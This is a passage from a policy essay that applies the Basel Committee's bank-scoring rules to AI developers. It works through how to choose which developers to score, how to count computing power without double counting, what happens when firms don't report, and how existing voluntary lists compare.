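The last column avoids the problem of the zero by using odds. Every 200 points on CAISI's scale triple the odds of solving a task, and ratios of odds stay the same wherever the scale starts. But adding up the odds makes little sense, because two developers with identical models don't together have one that is twice as capable. This version would also miss F, for the same reason as before. If all four models gained 460 points, DeepSeek's would be as capable as GPT-5.5 is in the table, but its share score would still be 580.

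Test scores are more useful when a regulator compares them with a fixed level. Tests can also go out of date, since models soon answer nearly every question correctly. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, GPT-5.5 scored 96–100% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 96–97%, so these tests hardly distinguish the two. On CAISI's hacking test, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 32%. The best score on Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) deals with this by placing models and tests on a single scale, which new tests can extend as models master the old ones.

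Exhausted tests are a serious problem for ranking developers but matter much less for a danger line. If the line is the ability to take over a certain kind of network, every model that does so reliably is above it, and the regulator doesn't need to know which is best. The regulator would have to revise the test when defences improved, because an attack that no longer works on real networks shouldn't count.

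Each danger needs its own line, since general scores can hide large differences. Kimi K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of text answers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), but it was far behind the leaders in the hacking tests by UK AISI and CAISI. The order of the leaders also depends on the skill measured. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's general index with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, while Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

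Testing models has weaknesses that measuring computing power doesn't. A regulator can count chips before training starts, but it can test a model only once some version of it exists. A developer that wanted to avoid duties could also make its model perform badly on the tests. And testers will underestimate a model if they don't find the best way to use it. AISI thinks it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly for this reason.

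The regulator could still use computing power to choose which models to test, if it kept lowering the threshold for testing. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes this point about compute thresholds and adds that they would stop working if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. If the computing power required falls tenfold a year, a threshold of 40 units today would have to drop to 4 next year, which would include F's models, and to 0.4 the year after.

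The regulator would also have to test open-weight models before their release. After release, it could still impose duties on F, but anyone with a copy of F's model could remove the safeguards and keep using the model.

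## Which AI developers belong in the sample

A regulator can't calculate anyone's share until it has decided whose figures to add up. For banks, the Basel Committee has four rules:

1. The 75 largest banks by total exposures, including those of their insurance subsidiaries, belong to the main sample.
2. Last year's G-SIBs stay in the main sample unless supervisors agree that there is a compelling reason to remove one.
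3. National supervisors may add other banks by judgement, subject to certain criteria.
4. Banks outside the main sample whose exposures exceeded 200 billion euros at the previous year-end must publish the same thirteen indicators. They form an additional sample, which doesn't count toward the totals and receives no scores.

The rule about last year's G-SIBs matters because size alone decides who is among the 75, while the score depends on five categories. A bank that specialises in custody could fall to 76th by size and still be very hard to replace. Without the rule, it would no longer be scored.

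Banks move between the groups. The Basel Committee's lists show that the American broker Charles Schwab dropped from the main sample to the additional sample at the end of 2023, after three years, and China's Bank of Ningbo moved the other way a year later. Libertucci and colleagues could compare scores for 2013 and 2022 at only 61 banks, so roughly a fifth of the 75 places went to different banks.

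### A fixed number and a fixed floor

A bank has to be larger each year to get into a sample with a fixed number of places, while a fixed size floor lets more banks in over time. The two samples together grew from 86 banks in 2013 to 107 in 2022, according to Libertucci and colleagues. The main sample kept about 75 places throughout, so the additional sample must have roughly tripled.

The floor of 200 billion euros fell from about 23% of the main sample's average exposures at the end of 2013 to about 13% at the end of 2024. With AI computing capacity growing 2.6 times a year, a fixed floor would shrink by the same proportion, relative to the sample average, in seven months.

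To see how this affects the scores, we can add ten small developers, each with half a unit of computing power, to the sector of A to F and have every developer grow tenfold.

| Who is in the sample | Members at the start | Members after the growth | Total after the growth | A's score after the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six largest developers | 6 | 6 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Every developer with at least 1 unit | 6 | 16 | 1,050 | 3,810 |

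With the floor, A loses 5% of its score only because the regulator has started counting firms that already existed. The fixed number avoids this, but a newcomer now needs more than 40 units to displace F, where 4 used to be enough. A developer with 30 units, more than B had at the start, would be outside the sample, and the regulator would have no figures for it.

A fixed number is therefore better than a fixed floor for keeping scores comparable, but the floor is better for finding out which firms exist. The bank rules use both this way.

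### When the largest developer does not report

Suppose A refuses to report and the regulator simply leaves it out. The total falls from 100 units to 60, and B's score rises from 2,500 to 4,167, C's from 1,500 to 2,500, D's from 1,000 to 1,667, E's from 600 to 1,000 and F's from 400 to 667. In general,

score with a firm missing = correct score ÷ (1 − missing firm's share)

so the damage depends on who is missing. If F were the one that refused, the other scores would rise by only 4%.

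With a cut-off of 1,625 points, the correct list is A and B. Without A's figures, the list is B, C and D, so A avoids the duties and two of its smaller competitors take them on. A voluntary reporting scheme would reward A for withholding its figures.

A rough estimate is much better than a blank. If outsiders can tell only that A has between 30 and 50 units, F's score is between 364 and 444, which is far closer to the correct 400 than the 667 F gets when A is left blank. The regulator could also use the top of the range for any developer that doesn't report. A would then score 4,545 instead of 4,000 and would have a reason to report its real figures, but until it did, the other developers' scores would be about 9% too low.

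The bank sample has lost a member this way. Sberbank, its only Russian bank, last appears in the figures for 2021. Removing its figures from the totals would have raised the other banks' scores only slightly, because it made up far less than 40% of the sample.

### Which unit to count

The Basel Committee can score whole banking groups because nearly everything those groups do is finance. AI developers are often small parts of companies that do other things, or they depend on other companies for computing power, so the regulator can easily count the same chips twice or count chips unrelated to AI models. The table shows some possible mistakes in the sector of six developers.

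| Mistake | Total | A's score | F's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 4,000 | 400 |
| Counting 30 units that E's parent company uses for advertising | 130 | 3,077 | 308 |
| Counting B's 25 rented units again under their owner | 125 | 3,200 | 320 |
| Counting all 100 units again under the chipmaker that sold them | 200 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Letting ten firms that adapt A's model each report A's 40 units, plus 0.1 of their own | 501 | 798 | 80 |

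Google DeepMind is the best-known example of an AI laboratory inside a large company. If the regulator counted all of Google's chips, it would include those that rank advertisements. If it counted only those assigned to the laboratory, Google could lower its score by moving model training to another department. A sensible rule would make the whole group responsible but count only the computing power it uses to develop and run AI models, whichever department does the work. Some cases would still be borderline, such as a search engine that answers some questions with a language model.

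Existing arrangements treat Google and Google DeepMind as one. Google's chief executive signed the White House accord on AI in September 2026, and a Google DeepMind executive represents Google on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Basel rules allow a country that hosts a bank's subsidiary to apply the capital requirement to it separately. Britain could similarly impose duties directly on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters there.

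**A developer absorbed by another firm.** xAI became part of SpaceX in 2026, and lists now use either name. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, a regulator that entered both would count 615,000 H100 equivalents twice, and each of the other four large American developers would lose 9% of its score. If the regulator instead removed xAI because the company no longer exists, the other scores would rise by 11%. The new owner should take over the developer's place in the sample, its past figures and any duties. SpaceX's rocket business shouldn't count, which is easy to ensure when the indicator is computing power but not when it is revenue.

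A sample based on ownership would almost entirely miss OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing power, and would give their scores to cloud companies. Counting each chip once, under the company that decides which models run on it, solves this. But it leaves out the companies that rent out the chips, and the failure of one could stop several developers at once. A regulator worried about that should score data centre owners in a separate sample, where the same chips can be counted again without distorting the developers' scores.

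The chipmaker Nvidia sold developers a large part of the computing power they report, so adding its sales to the total would count those chips twice. The chips it uses to train its own models should count, as they would for any other developer, and by that measure it would probably be a minor developer. It matters mainly as a supplier, and a regulator would learn more about that role from its share of chip sales.

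**Chinese developers.** The main bank sample for the end of 2024 contains 19 Chinese banks and 12 American ones. Chinese authorities belong to the Basel Committee and collect the banks' figures. AI has no such body, and an American or European regulator has little power to make DeepSeek or Moonshot report. Leaving them out overstates every other developer's share. The regulator could add estimates of their computing power to the total, labelled as estimates, without imposing duties it couldn't enforce.

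**Publishers of open-weight models.** Suppose F publishes its model's weights, and hospitals and cloud companies use 20 units of their own to run it. If the regulator credited those units to F, its score would rise from 400 to 2,000. That would exaggerate the dependence on F, because the copies would keep working if F went bankrupt, and their users would lose only the updates. But leaving the 20 units out would give A a score of 4,000 when it has only a third of the computing power in use. The regulator should therefore credit the units to whoever runs the model. F remains responsible at release for the danger that somebody misuses the model, however few units F has.

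A laboratory that releases nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, has no customers or revenue, so a sample based on either would miss it. The regulator could find it by its computing power. If D released nothing and the regulator overlooked it for that reason, every other score would rise by 11%. Leaving D out would be correct for dependence harm, since no one relies on it. Leading developers that do release models pose the same problem because they keep stronger ones to themselves, so their reports should cover internal models too.

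**Firms that adapt others' models.** Thousands of companies retrain an existing model for a particular purpose, usually with very little computing power. They should report only the computing power they add. In the last row of the table, this would cut the total from 501 units to 101 and put A back at 3,960. An adapter may still deserve attention if its small addition removes a model's safeguards, but its share of computing power would not show this.

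### Who is on the existing lists

Governments and companies have already drawn up several lists of leading AI developers, mostly by asking who was willing to join.

The most recent list of developers comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls a month later (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

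This list consists of the companies that signed the accord, not companies chosen by measured size or capability. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the accord and sent it round before a White House lunch on 29 September. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the lunch, but their companies didn't sign. Nvidia is also a slightly odd inclusion because most of its business is selling chips, while the promised controls are supposed to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

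Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote the accord's statement that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If Congress did that and kept the list of six names, any developer that had declined to sign in September would be exempt.

The European Union's code of practice is much broader. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that about 26 companies were among the first to sign in August 2025, and that Meta had announced it would not. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, from Google to small European firms such as Pleias and LINAGORA, and notes that xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter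 is relevant only to the few developers of the most advanced models, so most of the signatories have joined for the chapters on transparency and copyright.

The members of the Frontier Model Forum include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a company must prove that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, document its safety procedures, and support the Forum financially for at least three years, according to the Forum's *Membership*. These conditions are reasonable for a group that shares safety research, but using them to choose a regulator's sample would be perverse, because they would exclude capable developers with poor safety procedures.

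| Company | White House accord | EU code | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Yes | Safety chapter only | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | No | No | No |

Only three companies are on all three lists, and the choice of list would noticeably change the scores. Among the five American developers for which Epoch AI has estimates, all of which signed the accord, OpenAI scores 2,845. If the regulator used the EU code instead, Meta would drop out and OpenAI would score 3,397. If it used the Forum's members, SpaceX would drop out and OpenAI would score 3,162. Including Amazon and Microsoft would lower the last two figures somewhat, but Epoch AI has no comparable estimates for them.

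Safety and transparency indexes can cover any company without its consent. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, graded eight developers in its AI Safety Index of December 2025, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, but not Microsoft or Amazon. An index can therefore fill some gaps in the official lists, but its publisher can't require anyone to provide figures.

Voluntary lists also change with the government. President Biden's administration collected commitments from 15 American companies in 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). President Trump's list is less than half as long, although the industry has grown a lot since then.

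A planned standards body may provide another list of developers. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Most American brokers that deal with the public have to belong to FINRA. If AI developers had to join the new body in the same way, it could be the first in the United States whose membership would make a usable sample, but optional membership would leave the same gaps as the accord.

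### A scored core and a wider reporting group

The bank rules suggest a better arrangement, in which a small core of developers would supply the totals and receive scores, and a larger group would report a few figures without being scored. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The same report describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. The larger group eases this dilemma a little, because the regulator can learn about a developer before deciding whether it needs further duties.

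How low the entry floor should be depends on how much notice the regulator wants:

reporting floor = size needed to join the core ÷ (yearly growth factor)^(years of notice)

Suppose a developer needs 4 units to join the core and newcomers grow fivefold a year. The floor has to be 0.8 units to give one year's notice and 0.16 units to give two. For a bank growing at 4.9% a year, a floor only 9% below the size needed for the core would give two years' notice.

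A floor of 20,000 H100 equivalents would be about a thirtieth of what SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers, had at the end of 2025. A newcomer growing fivefold a year would cross the floor roughly two years before reaching that size. The floor would include Reflection, which rents about 46,000 H100 equivalents. The number of reporters would remain manageable, because all the AI computing power running at the end of 2025 was enough for at most 800 developers at the floor, and the five American developers had about 300 times the floor between them.

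To limit the burden on small companies, developers in the reporting group would need to report only their computing power, their largest training run and whether they plan to publish the model's weights. The Basel Committee's instructions to banks for the end of 2024 run to 60 pages, which would be far too much for a start-up. Nearly all firms that adapt others' models would be below the floor.

No floor would have given much warning of xAI, which switched on 100,000 chips at once. Early admission by judgement helps in such cases, because a supervisor could add a developer to the core when it signs a contract for a large data centre, before the chips arrive. Supervisors could also admit developers such as Moonshot based on test results.

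Admitting the wrong developer would do little harm. If the regulator admitted a start-up with 1 unit that then failed to grow, the other scores would be 1% lower for a while. The larger risk is favouritism, since officials could admit a company they dislike and overlook one they want to protect. They should have to publish their reasons and rely on evidence that others can check, as bank supervisors must when they adjust a score.

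Leaving the core should be harder than entering it. Suppose the core has six places and three newcomers arrive with 30 units each. D, E and F lose their places, although their models are as capable as before and hospitals may still rely on them. The bank rule would keep in the sample any of the three that were on last year's list, but those that then fell below the cut-off would drop out a year later. For AI, it would be safer to require two or three years below the cut-off before a developer leaves the core, and a test as well for dangerous capabilities.

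Slow exit lowers the other developers' scores. With D, E and F still in the core, the total is 190 units and A scores 2,105. Without them, the total is 170 and A scores 2,353. The regulator could avoid this dispute by separating a developer's duties from its place in the total. D could move to the reporting group and stop counting toward the total but still have to protect its models and report incidents. A developer that closes down should leave as soon as the regulator has found out who now holds its models.

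The regulator would probably do better to leave the reporting group out of the totals and publish the core's share of the combined total every year. Including the group would give the regulator a more complete picture, and scores wouldn't jump whenever a developer moved between groups. But the group would grow every year under a fixed floor, and the scores would drift down. Libertucci and colleagues show that between 2013 and 2022, banks in the additional sample increased their share of the two samples' securities outstanding from 4% to 13%, and of their trading and available-for-sale securities from 3% to 12%. Similar growth in the reporting group's share would be a sign that the core had too few places. The Basel Committee reviews the size of its sample every three years, but an AI regulator would have to do so at least once a year.

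Confidentiality would be harder to arrange than for banks, which have to publish their indicators. AI developers treat their computing power as a trade secret, and publishing scores instead of units wouldn't protect it. B knows it has 25 units. If it sees that its score is 2,500, it can work out that the total is 100, and then use A's score of 4,000 to calculate that A has 40. The regulator could publish only broad bands, much as the FSB lists G-SIBs by bucket, and give each developer its exact score in private. B could still work out the total from its own score, but in a core of six it couldn't use that score to work out how the other 75 units were divided.
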